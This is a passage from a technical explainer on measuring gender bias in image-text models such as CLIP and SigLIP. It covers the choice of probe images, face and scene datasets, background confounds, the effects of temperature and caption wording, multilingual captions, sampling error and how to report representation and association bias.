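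They were more careful with PASS, a separate collection of 1.4 million pictures without people. They started from 100 million Flickr photographs, kept those with a suitable licence, and automatically removed those showing faces or bodies. They also limited each photographer to 80 pictures and paid annotators to look through what was left. The annotators flagged about 2% of the pictures. When the researchers checked two samples of 1,000, they found 15 pictures flagged by mistake and two minor misses. PASS could therefore serve as a second probe set. However, the annotators also had to flag personal information, mostly car licence plates, so PASS leaves out pictures of cars with readable plates.

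Automatic screening without a human check is riskier, because its errors are concentrated in certain categories. Yang and colleagues looked at 20 categories they expected to be difficult. In 50 pictures of gorillas, the detector marked 32 human faces that were not there, and in 50 pictures of volleyball it missed 10 real ones. Screening with this detector alone would remove many pictures of gorillas and keep some that show volleyball players' faces.

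Even perfect screening changes the mix of objects. Clothing makes up 4.4% of the ImageNet pictures that Yang and colleagues annotated, but only 2.2% of those without a face. The share of birds rises from 5.3% to 6.3%. If a model leans towards one gender on clothes but not on birds, its score will change after screening even if the people in the pictures had no effect. An auditor can correct for this by weighting the remaining pictures so that each category counts as much as it did before. But with 1,000 categories, a sample of 8,000 has only about eight pictures per category, and hardly any bridegroom pictures remain after screening. It is therefore better to screen the whole collection before sampling, and to weight by broad groups such as clothing and vehicles.

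### Is a tie evidence of a man?

A picture without people can still show something that people associate with one gender. CLIP, for example, linked ties and cars with men. If a tie counts as evidence of gender, the principle of indifference does not apply to a picture of one, and the even target is no longer justified.

Ties are correlated with men in ImageNet. In Dulhanty and Wong's audit, the program labelled 93% of the faces in the category "Windsor tie" as male, so a person pictured with a tie is probably a man. But it also labelled as male 94% of the faces in "barracouta" and 92% of those in "tench". Both are fish, and the faces probably belong to anglers posing with their catch. The program labelled 88% of the faces in "golden retriever" as female. Nobody would conclude from a picture of a tench in a pond that a man is involved, although the correlation is about as strong as it is for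 ties.

These percentages indicate who a person in the picture is likely to be, so they don't apply when the picture shows only a tie on a hanger. As with the parked car, inferring the owner would require figures on who owns ties, not on who appears in photographs with them. For cars, the two sets of figures could differ greatly.

Counting every correlation as evidence would also leave an auditor with almost no probe images. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) reports an experiment in which a classifier had to tell pictures of women from pictures of men using only the average amounts of red, green and blue in each picture. The pictures came from COCO and Open Images, two widely used collections of everyday scenes. Given one picture of each kind, the classifier ranked the two correctly 58% of the time in COCO and 59% in Open Images, compared with 50% for guessing. Since average colour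 is correlated with gender in both collections, even a picture of an empty beach would count as containing evidence of gender if any correlation were enough.

A more workable rule is that a picture contains relevant evidence only if it shows a person or a trace of a particular one, such as a portrait on the wall or a name on a door. Under this rule, an even target is fair for both the tie and the car. Some readers will find this too strict for ties, which, unlike fish, are conventionally for men. To address this, an auditor can also report the score without clothing and cosmetics. The auditor should remove the whole group and fix the list before running the model. A lean towards men on ties and a lean towards women on lipstick partly cancel in the average, so removing only one of them could produce almost any result.

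### People whose gender is hidden

Another kind of probe shows a person but no sign of the person's gender. It then makes sense to ask whether the person is a man or a woman, and these pictures are common in practice, for example when workers wear protective gear or stand far from the camera. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate pictures of faceless or obscured figures at work in 15 occupations, with 60 pictures for most occupations. A human annotator checked every picture and discarded any with visible gender markers. The researchers then tested four models that answer questions about pictures in words, unlike CLIP, which scores captions.

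When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, and called 80% of the delivery drivers male. The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" and allowed only a one-word answer. The table shows some of the results next to the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

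| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" answers, lowest and highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% in all four |
| Pilot | 7% | 58–88% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88–98% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

Choosing a target is harder here than for empty cars, because a base rate is clearly relevant to a figure in firefighting gear. But the choice hardly matters in this case, because the models label too many pictures "male" by either target. With the 15 occupations weighted equally, they labelled 76% to 88% of the pictures "male". That is well above an even split, and further above men's share of the workforce in these occupations, which is 42% on the same average.

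These percentages are not comparable with CLIP's average probabilities, though. If a model always gives its most probable word, a probability of 0.51 for "male" on every picture turns into 100% "male" answers. The forced choice therefore shows which way a model leans much better than how strongly it leans. A generated figure has no actual gender, so none of the answers can be right or wrong. The researchers partly addressed worries about generated pictures by repeating the test with real photographs of construction workers and nurses, and the answers were very similar (a correlation of 0.90).

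The study also looks inside the models with a measure called LALS, the Latent Association Leaning Score. These models cut a picture into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer as the network processes it. LALS compares these lists with the model's representations of two sets of words, one male ("man", "father", "husband") and one female ("woman", "mother", "wife"):

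1. Take the representation of patch $t$ at layer $\ell$ and project it into the space that the model uses for text.
2. Find the $k$ gendered words closest to it. The study uses $k = 20$.
3. Count each female word as $+1$ and each male word as $-1$, and take the average.

$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_k} g_i$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_k$ is the set of the $k$ closest words and $g_i$ is the value of word $i$. If 14 of the 20 words are female and 6 are male, the patch scores 0.4. The picture's score is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

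For firefighters, the score leaned male in every layer. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle of the network, then fell sharply towards the last layer, and the models mostly output "male". The opposite pattern, a male lean inside the network with a "female" output, never occurred. An audit of the outputs alone would therefore miss the female association in the middle layers, which might matter to anyone who reuses those representations, for example in image search.

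When the researchers shuffled the male and female labels of the words, 98% of the LALS signal disappeared, as it should. LALS agreed only moderately with a separate classifier trained on pictures with visible gender (a correlation of 0.52). The researchers also acknowledge that every score depends on the projection in the first step, and that they have not tested how sensitive the results are to it.

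In one experiment, changing a construction worker's hat to pink cut the male signal roughly in half, and pink scrubs more than doubled a nurse's female signal compared with blue ones. A human annotator may see no gender in a figure in blue scrubs, but the colour still affects the model. Anyone building a test set of images should vary the colours within each occupation, so that the effect of the occupation can be separated from the effect of its usual clothes.

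The study also includes a small test on 10 pictures without people. The average LALS was 0.001, and the scores varied very little. This is weak evidence against CLIP's association of cars with men, because the sample is very small, the models are different, and the CLIP test forces a choice between two captions, which LALS never does.

### FairFace, UTKFace and MIAP

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used three labelled data sets to measure association bias. Two contain faces, and the third, MIAP, contains whole scenes. The researchers included MIAP because cultural biases extend beyond faces to objects and social practices.

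| | FairFace | UTKFace | MIAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 108,501 faces | about 20,000 faces | 100,000 pictures with 454,331 boxes around people |
| Main source | Flickr | two older face collections and the web | Open Images |
| Content | one face | one face | a scene, often with several people |
| Labels | gender, age group, seven race groups | gender, age, fewer race groups | perceived gender presentation, perceived age range |

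In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) wanted a collection that white faces did not dominate. They labelled a first batch of about 7,000 faces, estimated the mix of groups in each country's photographs, and adjusted how many faces they took from each country. In the later stages they left out the United States and Europe. Three crowd workers labelled each face, and a label stood if two of them agreed. The researchers then trained a model on these labels and checked by hand the faces on which the model and the workers disagreed. This check catches many errors but misses those that the workers and the model both make.

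UTKFace is smaller and draws partly on photographs of celebrities. Kärkkäinen and Joo warn that its makers also searched the web for phrases such as "Asian boy", which may return mostly stereotypical faces. This is a drawback when the images are used to test a classifier for stereotypes.

MIAP's advantage is that annotators drew boxes around everybody in each picture. Schumann and colleagues explain that in the original Open Images, a classifier proposed labels for each picture, people confirmed them, and annotators then drew boxes only for the most specific labels. If the confirmed labels were "person" and "woman", the men in the picture got no box. In one wedding picture, the bride had a box but the groom didn't, and in a military picture, a woman in uniform had no box. According to *Data Cards* (2022), which documents the data set, almost 100,000 of MIAP's boxes have no counterpart in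 the older annotations.

The missing boxes matter because Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used only those MIAP pictures that contain a single perceived gender. With the old boxes, the wedding picture would have counted as a picture of a woman alone, and any label the model gave to the groom would have counted towards women. However, the filter also removes scenes in which men and women appear together, such as many offices and hospital wards. An auditor also has to decide how to treat a picture of one perceived man and one person of unknown gender, and should state the rule, because 40% of the boxes are "unknown".

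Testing a model on faces measures something different from testing it on scenes. If a model gives "nurse" a higher probability on FairFace pictures of women than of men, the difference can only come from the faces and whatever hair, clothing or background is left around them. MIAP pictures show scenes, so the difference there may come from the setting, such as a hospital.

### Backgrounds and objects

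Suppose a model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.30 in hospitals and 0.05 everywhere else, regardless of who is in the picture. If 20% of the women's pictures and 8% of the men's were taken in hospitals, the averages are 0.10 for women and 0.07 for men. The association bias is 0.03, even though replacing every woman with a man would not change any output. The score is correct as defined, and a user of the model would see "nurse" more often with women, but the difference comes from how often each group was photographed in hospitals, not from a reaction to the person's gender.

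This problem is common in real collections. In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) sorted the COCO training pictures by the gendered words in their captions and found 30,541 of men and 11,781 of women. Equalizing the numbers would not be enough, because men are over-represented in sports scenes and women in kitchens. A classifier trained on COCO pictures with every person blacked out still correctly told a picture of a man from a picture of a woman in 63% of pairs, compared with 72% when the people were visible.

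They also scored a search method that only compared word counts in captions with the gendered words removed, so those words could not bias it. They used MaxSkew, the image search score from the previous section, here measured relative to the gender shares of the collection. On the top 25 results, the word-count method scored 0.29 and CLIP 0.28. A random ranking scored 0.15, because 25 results rarely match the collection's shares. On these pictures, the score could not distinguish CLIP from a method that had no access to gender.

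GenSynth is a set of edited pictures made from COCO pictures that each show one person. The box around the person was cut out, and an image-editing model produced a male and a female version, which were each pasted back into the unchanged background. After poor edits were filtered out, 3,973 pairs remained. Every background appears with the same mix of genders, so background no longer correlates with gender.

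On GenSynth, CLIP's score for the top 25 results was 0.23, down from 0.27 on the original pictures. The scores of the five models tested also moved closer together, ranging from 0.23 to 0.29 on the originals but only from 0.22 to 0.24 on the edited pairs. Smith and colleagues conclude that measured gender bias is largely due to backgrounds and similar cues. The scores support a weaker claim, that backgrounds explain much of the difference between models, since most of each model's score remained after the editing. The edits were also imperfect. Making a person "more feminine" risked adding pink clothes, and "more masculine" a beard. The filter also relied on CLIP's embeddings, so the test pictures were selected partly using one of the models being tested.

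Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, took a simpler approach and changed everything except the person. They first checked how well single features predict gender in four data sets with equal numbers of men and women. In MIAP, a classifier that received only a list of the detected objects was right 73% of the time. Accuracy was 58% with either the background alone or a blurry grid of colours, and 52% with brightness alone, which is hardly better than guessing.

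They then blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, blurred the background, shifted the colours or changed the brightness, and computed the bias score again. If $M$ is the score on the original pictures and $M'$ the score on the altered ones, the change in percent is

$$\Delta = 100 \times \left| \frac{M - M'}{M} \right|$$

For five CLIP-type models on MIAP, blacking out 10% of the objects changed MaxSkew by 3% to 18%, and slightly blurring the background changed it by 5% to 22%. A SigLIP model was the least sensitive to missing objects on MIAP, at 3% to 4%. The largest change for any CLIP-type model was 51%, from a strong blur on the PHASE data set. Changing the brightness mostly had an effect of less than 2%, which suggests that the scores do not change just because the pictures have been altered.

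Models that answer in words showed much larger changes. Their score was the difference between men and women in how often the model answered "yes" to questions such as whether the person could become a teacher. On MIAP, a strong background blur changed one model's score by 203%. Such percentages can exaggerate small changes, because 203% of a one-point difference is only about two percentage points, and the researchers excluded only original differences below half a point. $\Delta$ also uses an absolute value, so it does not show whether the bias grew or shrank.

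A change in the ranking of models is easier to interpret. On the FACET data set, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased when some objects were removed from the images. A developer looking for the least biased model could easily have chosen a different one after this small edit.

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a data set free of such features, so they recommend publishing the bias score together with the average $\Delta$. In their example, a model with a bias of 0.05 and a $\Delta$ of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a $\Delta$ of 50%. They also suggest combining the two numbers into a single score, $\text{bias} \times (1 + \alpha\Delta)$, where $\alpha$ is a user-chosen weight. But with $\alpha = 1$, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, which contradicts their judgment that the first is more reliably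 unbiased. The first model scores lower only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2. It seems better to report the two numbers side by side.

### When the direction changes with the data set

The choice of pictures may change the direction of a measured bias as well as its size. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) had six models write captions for two sets of pictures, with one person in each picture. They compared how often the captions gave the wrong gender for men and for women. Three of the six models had a higher error rate for men on one set and for women on the other.

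| Model | COCO pictures (1,065 per gender) | DCI pictures (119 per gender) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −0.94 | +0.84 |
| MiniCPM | −0.09 | +0.84 |
| Qwen3-VL | +0.19 | −0.84 |
| Idefics3 | −1.69 | −1.68 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.00 | −0.84 |

The figures are in percentage points, and with 119 pictures per gender, one error equals 0.84 points. Each of the three reversals therefore depends on a difference of one caption in the second set. In the COCO set, MiniCPM's difference is also one caption and Qwen3-VL's is two. One more mistake on the other gender would have erased any of these reversals, so they are weak evidence that the direction of bias depends on the data set.

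The same study has stronger evidence that the gender gap depends on the task. Phi-3.5-vision had almost no gap when it wrote captions for the COCO pictures. When it had to choose between "his" and "her" for people at work in the VisoGender pictures, its error rate was 13 points higher for men than for women, and 36 points higher when the pronoun referred to a second person in the picture. The first of these tests had only 69 pictures per gender, so 13 points is nine pictures, but changing the result for a single caption would not erase the gap. Because the pictures and the task changed together, we cannot tell which of them caused the difference. An auditor would have to run both tasks on the same pictures to find out.

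## Computing representation bias

With a target fixed and the probe images chosen, an auditor can compute representation bias in six steps:

1. Write one caption per group by putting a group word such as "man" into a template such as "a photo of a ...". The caption can also be the bare word.
2. Run every caption and every picture through the model, and compute the similarity of each picture to each caption.
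3. Turn each picture's similarities into probabilities with the softmax, using the model's own temperature.
4. Average each group's probability over all the pictures.
5. Subtract each average from the group's target share, $\pi_k$.
6. Ignore the signs and take the largest gap.

In the following invented example, the captions are "man" and "woman" and the target is an even split.

| Picture | p(man) | p(woman) | Higher score |
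|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | 0.9 | 0.1 | man |
| Tie on a hanger | 0.8 | 0.2 | man |
| Hammer | 0.7 | 0.3 | man |
| Handbag | 0.3 | 0.7 | woman |
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.4 | man |
| **Average** | **0.66** | **0.34** | **man in 4 of 5** |

The average for "man" is 0.16 above its target and the average for "woman" is 0.16 below, so the representation bias is 0.16. Without the handbag picture, which offsets part of the bias toward "man" on the other pictures, it would be 0.25.

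With two captions and target shares that sum to one, the two gaps are always the same size, so taking the largest gap only matters with three or more groups. Suppose a model's averages for "young", "middle-aged" and "old" are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the target is one third each. The gaps are 0.17, 0.03 and 0.13, so the representation bias is 0.17. That number alone doesn't show which age group the model favours, so it helps to publish the averages too.

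### Three published conventions

Three studies from Google DeepMind use different units to report how much more a model associates images with one gender than the other. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use mean parity, the average of p(man) minus p(woman). Tschannen and colleagues report "representation bias" as a percentage, and explain that a score of about 35.5% means the model prefers "men" to "women" for more than 85.5% of random images. Their score is therefore the difference between that rate and 50%. Wang and colleagues report the rate itself, as the share of images that the model matches to "Male" over "Female".

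| Study | Statistic | No lean | Strongest lean towards men | Five-picture example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Mean parity | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Tschannen and colleagues | Deviation from 50% | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| Wang and colleagues | Preference rate | 50% | 100% | 80% |

Some of these convert exactly. Write $a$ for the average of p(man). With two captions, the average of p(woman) is $1-a$, so

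$$\text{mean parity} = a-(1-a) = 2a-1$$

$$\text{representation bias} = \left|a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right| = \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\text{mean parity}\right|$$

When the target is an even split, representation bias is half the absolute value of mean parity. Doubling representation bias therefore recovers the size of the imbalance but not its direction.

The preference rate $r$ also converts to a deviation from 50%, $|r-\tfrac{1}{2}|$. A rate of 85.5%, which Wang and colleagues report for one of their models, is a deviation of 35.5%. This deviation doesn't show direction either, so the 7.3% that Tschannen and colleagues report for one SigLIP 2 model could mean that the model prefers "men" for 57.3% of images or for 42.7%.

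The units are easy to confuse. In the example, the mean parity of 0.32 and the deviation of 30% are close only by coincidence, since mean parity runs to 1 and the deviation to 50%. A reader who took 35.5% for a mean parity would conclude that the average p(man) was 0.68. It is also somewhat unclear which quantity Tschannen and colleagues computed, because they cite the 2024 definition, which averages probabilities, but their explanation describes a count. If they averaged probabilities, 35.5% would mean an average p(man) of 0.855, and the model's preference rate could be quite different.

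### Why averages and counts do not convert

A preference rate records only which caption scored higher on each picture. An average also depends on the size of the difference. When "man" has the higher score, p(man) can be anything from 0.5 to 1, and otherwise it is somewhere between 0 and 0.5. For a given preference rate, then, the average can be anywhere in the range

$$\frac{r}{2} \le a \le \frac{1+r}{2}$$

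A preference rate of 80% for "man" is compatible with any average p(man) from 0.4 to 0.9. The two measures can therefore show bias in opposite directions. If p(man) is 0.55 on four of five pictures and 0.05 on the fifth, the average is 0.45, which leans towards women, but the preference rate for "man" is still 80%.

The two measures can also differ on whether a model is noticeably biased. If "man" is more similar than "woman" to every picture, but only by 0.0001, then p(man) is 0.5025 each time at a temperature of 0.01. The representation bias is 0.0025, which is almost perfect, while the preference rate is 100%, the worst possible. The preference rate ignores the size of the difference, as do the one-word guesses in the study by Marin-Llobet and colleagues.

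Which number matters more depends on how the classifier is used. If an application shows only the highest-scoring label, its users would see "man" on every picture, and the preference rate reflects what they see. If it passes the probabilities to another program that weighs them against other evidence, a constant probability of 0.5025 would hardly matter.

In an appendix, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also report the median of p(man) minus p(woman), which is 0.4 for the five pictures. A positive median means that the model gives "man" the higher probability on at least half of the pictures, so the median, unlike the mean, cannot have the opposite sign from the majority. Its size still depends on the probabilities, and therefore on the temperature.

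### Temperature

Earlier, similarities of 0.22 for "man" and 0.20 for "woman" gave "man" a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 0.01. At a temperature of 0.05, the same similarities give 0.60. The table below applies other temperatures to the five pictures, keeping the similarities fixed and assuming that the original probabilities came from a temperature of 0.01.

| Temperature | Average p(man) | Representation bias | Mean parity | Preference rate |
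|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.502 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 80% |

Changing the temperature never changes the preference rate, because dividing both similarities by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. As the temperature approaches zero, every probability approaches 0 or 1, so the average probability approaches the preference rate.

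Because each CLIP model learns its own temperature, two models with identical similarities can have different mean parity. This could in principle affect the comparisons in the 2024 study. Reporting the preference rate alongside mean parity is a simple check. If mean parity falls after a developer rebalances the training data but the preference rate doesn't change, the model may have become less confident without becoming less biased.

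An auditor should normally use the temperature that comes with the model, because that is what users will get. The formula in the 2024 study divides by a temperature, but the code that Zhai and colleagues published for SigLIP multiplies by a number $t$, so $t = 100$ corresponds to a temperature of 0.01. Leaving out this scaling is the same as using a temperature of 1, which gives a model with a clear lean a nearly perfect score, as the last row of the table shows.

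### Why studies of SigLIP count preferences

Suppose a SigLIP model has a learned scale $t$ of 100 and an offset $b$ of −12, and a picture has a similarity of 0.10 to "man" and 0.08 to "woman". The two sigmoid scores are 0.12 and 0.02. There are at least three ways to get a p(man) from them:

- Take the score as it is, which gives 0.12.
- Divide it by the sum of the two scores, which gives 0.87.
- Apply a softmax to the scaled similarities, which gives 0.88.

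None of these is clearly right. The first leaves most of the probability unassigned, and the other two make the model look confident about a picture that it matched with neither caption. But the sigmoid and the softmax both preserve the order of the similarities, so "man" scores higher than "woman" under all three. A preference rate therefore doesn't require choosing among them.

Tschannen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report how often their SigLIP-type models prefer one label over another. They presumably chose this measure because SigLIP's scores are not calibrated, the same reason given earlier for association bias.

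Calibration is a weaker reason than it seems for treating the two kinds of model differently. The CLIP models in the 2024 study learned to pick the right caption out of a batch of 16,384, so their training did not ensure that a softmax over two captions would match real frequencies. For a picture of an empty car, there is no real frequency of men to match. The better argument for counting is that the result does not depend on the scale or the offset, which makes it easier to compare across models of either kind.

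The auditor needs a rule for counting ties. Many models run in bfloat16, a low-precision number format that represents values around 0.2 in steps of about 0.001, so two similarities that differ by less than that can come out equal. Standard code for finding the highest score picks the first caption in a tie, so listing "man" first can bias the count towards men. The auditor can compute the similarities at higher precision or count each tie as half a preference for each group.

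### Group words and templates

In the notation used earlier, the difference in similarity that determines p(man) is

$$l_{\text{man}} - l_{\text{woman}} = \langle z^v, w \rangle, \qquad w = z^t_{\text{man}} - z^t_{\text{woman}}$$

where $z^v$ is the embedding of the picture and $w$ is the difference between the embeddings of the two captions. The captions affect the result only through $w$, which is the same for every picture. If that one list of numbers is a poor representation of gender, so is every score that comes from it.

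Changing the wording can change the length of $w$, its direction, or both. If a template makes the captions more alike and halves $w$ without changing its direction, every difference in similarity also halves, which has the same effect as doubling the temperature. Mean parity then moves towards zero, and the preference rate stays the same. If the direction changes, some pictures may switch between "man" and "woman", and all the scores can change.

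In the published studies, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used "man" and "woman", while Wang and colleagues used "Male" and "Female". A man is an adult human, but "male" also applies to boys and animals. This matters for ImageNet, which contains many pictures of animals, including roosters, drakes and peacocks, which are male, and hens, which are female. These are only a handful of its 1,000 categories, so they can move the preference rate by only a few tenths of a percentage point and cannot explain rates around 85%. The other effects of the change in wording are unknown, and measuring them would require running both pairs of words on the same model and images. Capitalization could also affect some models, though not SigLIP 2, which converts all text to lower case first.

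Templates also vary. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025), a re-examination of a method for making CLIP fairer, used the template "Image of a [GENDER] person" to predict the gender of faces with CLIP. On pictures without people, this template helps by ruling out male animals. It also falsely implies that these pictures show a person, but since both captions do this, much of the effect should cancel in $w$.

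The clearest evidence that templates matter comes from text. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) tested language models that fill in missing words, including BERT-large. For that model, "indirect" templates gave a gender bias score of 2.49 for traits related to empathy, while "direct" templates gave 0.07. The indirect templates detected bias in four kinds of character trait, and the direct templates detected it in none of them. The choice of gendered words mattered much less. Cutting the list from 94 pairs to 7 common ones, such as "daughter" and "son", lowered the scores, and a couple of results were no longer statistically significant. These models do not process images, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to CLIP, but the difference between templates is a good reason to try more than one.

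*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), another study of language models, measures the effect of changing a prompt as the absolute difference between the proportions that two matched prompts produce, which ranges from 0 (no change) to 1. If a CLIP model scores "man" above "woman" on 85% of pictures when the prompts are bare words and on 78% when they use "a photo of a ...", the difference is 0.07. The difference can miss changes that cancel out. If a new template switches 10% of the pictures from "man" to "woman" and another 10% the other way, the preference rate stays the same. An auditor should therefore also count the pictures that switch.

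An auditor can depend less on a single caption by using several matched pairs, such as "man" and "woman", "male person" and "female person", and "gentleman" and "lady". The auditor computes the score for each pair separately and reports the average and the range. Choosing only the pair with the highest or lowest score would make the result depend on one pair of captions again.

### The language of the prompt

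Many newer models accept captions in dozens of languages. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tests three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages. M-CLIP's text network learned to reproduce, from a translated caption, the embedding CLIP gives the English original. NLLB-CLIP uses the text network of a translation model, and CAPIVARA-CLIP had extra training on captions machine-translated into languages such as Portuguese, Hindi and Xhosa.

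Al Sahili and colleagues used about 11,000 faces from FairFace, with equal numbers of men and women, and kept the pictures and each model's temperature the same for every language. Within one model, any difference between languages must therefore come from the captions. They measured how differently the model linked men's and women's faces with certain captions, including captions about crime. A skew of 0 means no difference between the genders, and a skew of 1 means that one gender's average score is twice the other's. The results for crime were:

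| Caption language | M-CLIP | NLLB-CLIP | CAPIVARA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.87 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 0.12 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| French | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Portuguese | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Slovenian | 0.08 | 2.12 | 0.31 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Farsi | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Turkish | 1.27 | 0.11 | 1.08 |
| Xhosa | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.22 |

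For CAPIVARA-CLIP, the skew is more than 13 times as large in Xhosa as in Finnish, although the faces are identical. A score from English captions can therefore be a poor guide to the same model's bias in another language. The skew is a form of association bias, however, so this result does not show how much a representation bias score would change.

The reasons for the differences are less clear. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that languages with grammatical gender amplify stereotypes. Turkish does not fit this conclusion well, since it has no grammatical gender but has the highest skew for M-CLIP and the second highest for CAPIVARA-CLIP. The ranking of languages also differs between models. On a second set of faces, CAPIVARA-CLIP's skew stayed almost the same in Xhosa, at 1.20, but fell from 1.08 to 0.19 in Turkish. Some of the study's other figures also need care because its text and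 tables do not always agree. For CAPIVARA-CLIP in Portuguese, the text gives a skew of 1.05 and the table gives 0.44.

Part of the variation may come from translation. OpenAI's o3 model translated the captions, and the researchers warn that its errors would affect the results, especially in languages with less training text. The models may also handle some languages poorly. M-CLIP gave a non-human label to 0.4% of the FairFace portraits in English but 3.8% in Xhosa. An unusual score in Xhosa may therefore reflect errors in processing the language as well as a stereotype.

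The published version of the study added SigLIP 2. According to the abstract, SigLIP 2 had smaller skews than the other models for some traits, but it inherited the crime associations of English and amplified them in languages with few captions, such as Xhosa. Al Sahili and colleagues warn that averages over languages can hide such problems. For representation bias, this means computing a separate score for each language users are likely to write in.

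The group words may not translate directly. Turkish *erkek* can mean both "man" and "male", so the English distinction between the two pairs of words does not carry over. A caption that is neutral in English may also become gendered. The Spanish and French captions in the study translate "person" as *persona* and *personne*, which are both grammatically feminine, and many of the adjectives take feminine endings to match. Adding a neutral third caption could therefore introduce a lean toward one gender that was absent in English. A native speaker should check the captions.

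### Sampling error

A different random sample of pictures would give a slightly different score. For a preference rate $r$ from $n$ independently chosen pictures, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

A rate of 85.5% has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points when measured on 8,000 pictures, as in the 2024 study, and about 4.9 points when measured on 200.

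For an average probability, the margin is $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of p(man) across the pictures. In the five-picture example $s$ is 0.23, so with 8,000 equally varied pictures the margin would be 0.005. The margin for mean parity is twice as large because mean parity changes twice as fast as the average. For the five pictures themselves, the margin is about 0.29 after allowing for the small sample. The average of 0.66 is within that margin of 0.5, so it is not evidence of a lean.

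These formulas describe how well the sample represents the collection it came from. If the auditor wants to draw conclusions about everyday objects in general, the margin of error is larger, because the categories in the collection are themselves a sample and pictures in the same category tend to get similar answers. A model that answers "man" for one picture of a fire engine probably does so for others. With eight pictures per category and a correlation of 0.3 between answers in the same category, the margin for the 85.5% rate would grow from 0.8 to about 1.4 percentage points. The auditor can estimate the larger margin by repeatedly drawing whole categories at random, with replacement, and recomputing the score each time.

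Neither margin covers the effects of the captions' wording or of the random starting point in training. Repeating the test with other captions shows the effect of wording. Estimating the effect of the starting point requires training the model more than once, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did.

The absolute value causes a different kind of error, which pushes the score up. Suppose a perfectly even-handed model prefers "man" for exactly half of all possible pictures. In a sample of 100, it might prefer "man" for 46 or for 54, and both count as a deviation of 4 points. Errors in opposite directions no longer cancel, so the average deviation over many samples is above zero. It is approximately

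$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 4 points for 100 pictures and 0.4 points for 8,000. With five pictures, an even-handed model would show an average deviation of 19 points, and would give a result at least as lopsided as the four to one in the example 37.5% of the time.

This error matters most for models with little bias. If the true rate is 85.5%, a sample of 100 will almost never fall below 50%, so taking the absolute value changes nothing, and subtracting 4 points to correct for it would make the estimate worse. The lowest score that Tschannen and colleagues report, 4.9%, is only slightly above what an unbiased model would average on 100 pictures, though on 8,000 pictures it would be clear evidence of bias.

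Sampling error inflates the score more when there are more groups, because the score is the largest of the groups' gaps. For example, an unbiased model would be equally likely to score each of the ten steps of the Monk scale highest on any picture. Over 100 pictures, the share of any one step would miss its 10% target by about 2.4 percentage points on average, but the largest of the ten gaps would average between 5 and 6 points. An auditor can estimate this baseline for any number of groups by simulating an unbiased model on the same number of pictures.

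### What to report

Another researcher should be able to repeat the calculation and convert the result to other units. A report therefore needs to state:

- the exact version of the model and the image resolution, since Tschannen and colleagues list different scores for the same model size at different resolutions;
- every caption word for word, with its language and the source of any translation;
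- the collection and number of pictures, how the auditor sampled them, and whether any show people;
- the target, and the reason for it;
- the temperature, the method of turning similarities into probabilities, and the rule for ties;
- the average probability for each group and, with two groups, the preference rate, both with their direction and margin of error;
- the range of scores across captions, and the share of pictures that switched.

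For two groups, most of this fits into a few lines. If the five-picture results had come from a proper sample, the entry might read: "English captions 'man' and 'woman'; 8,000 random ImageNet pictures, screened for people; 50/50 target; softmax at temperature 0.01; average p(man) 0.66 ± 0.005; 'man' preferred on 80% of pictures, ± 0.9 percentage points."

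## Computing association bias

With group-labelled pictures of people and a list of labels such as occupations, an auditor can compute association bias in five steps:

1. Write a caption for each label, avoiding words such as "policeman" that already name a gender.
2. Run every caption and every picture through the model, and turn the similarities into a probability for each label on each picture.
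3. Average each label's probability over the pictures in a group, and again over the pictures outside it.
4. Subtract one average from the other.
5. Repeat this for every group, ignore the signs and take the largest gap.

In the following invented example, every picture shows either one woman or one man.

| Label | Average for women | Average for men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
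| Engineer | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Librarian | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |

The association bias is the largest gap, 0.20. The columns don't sum to one because the model scores each occupation separately here.

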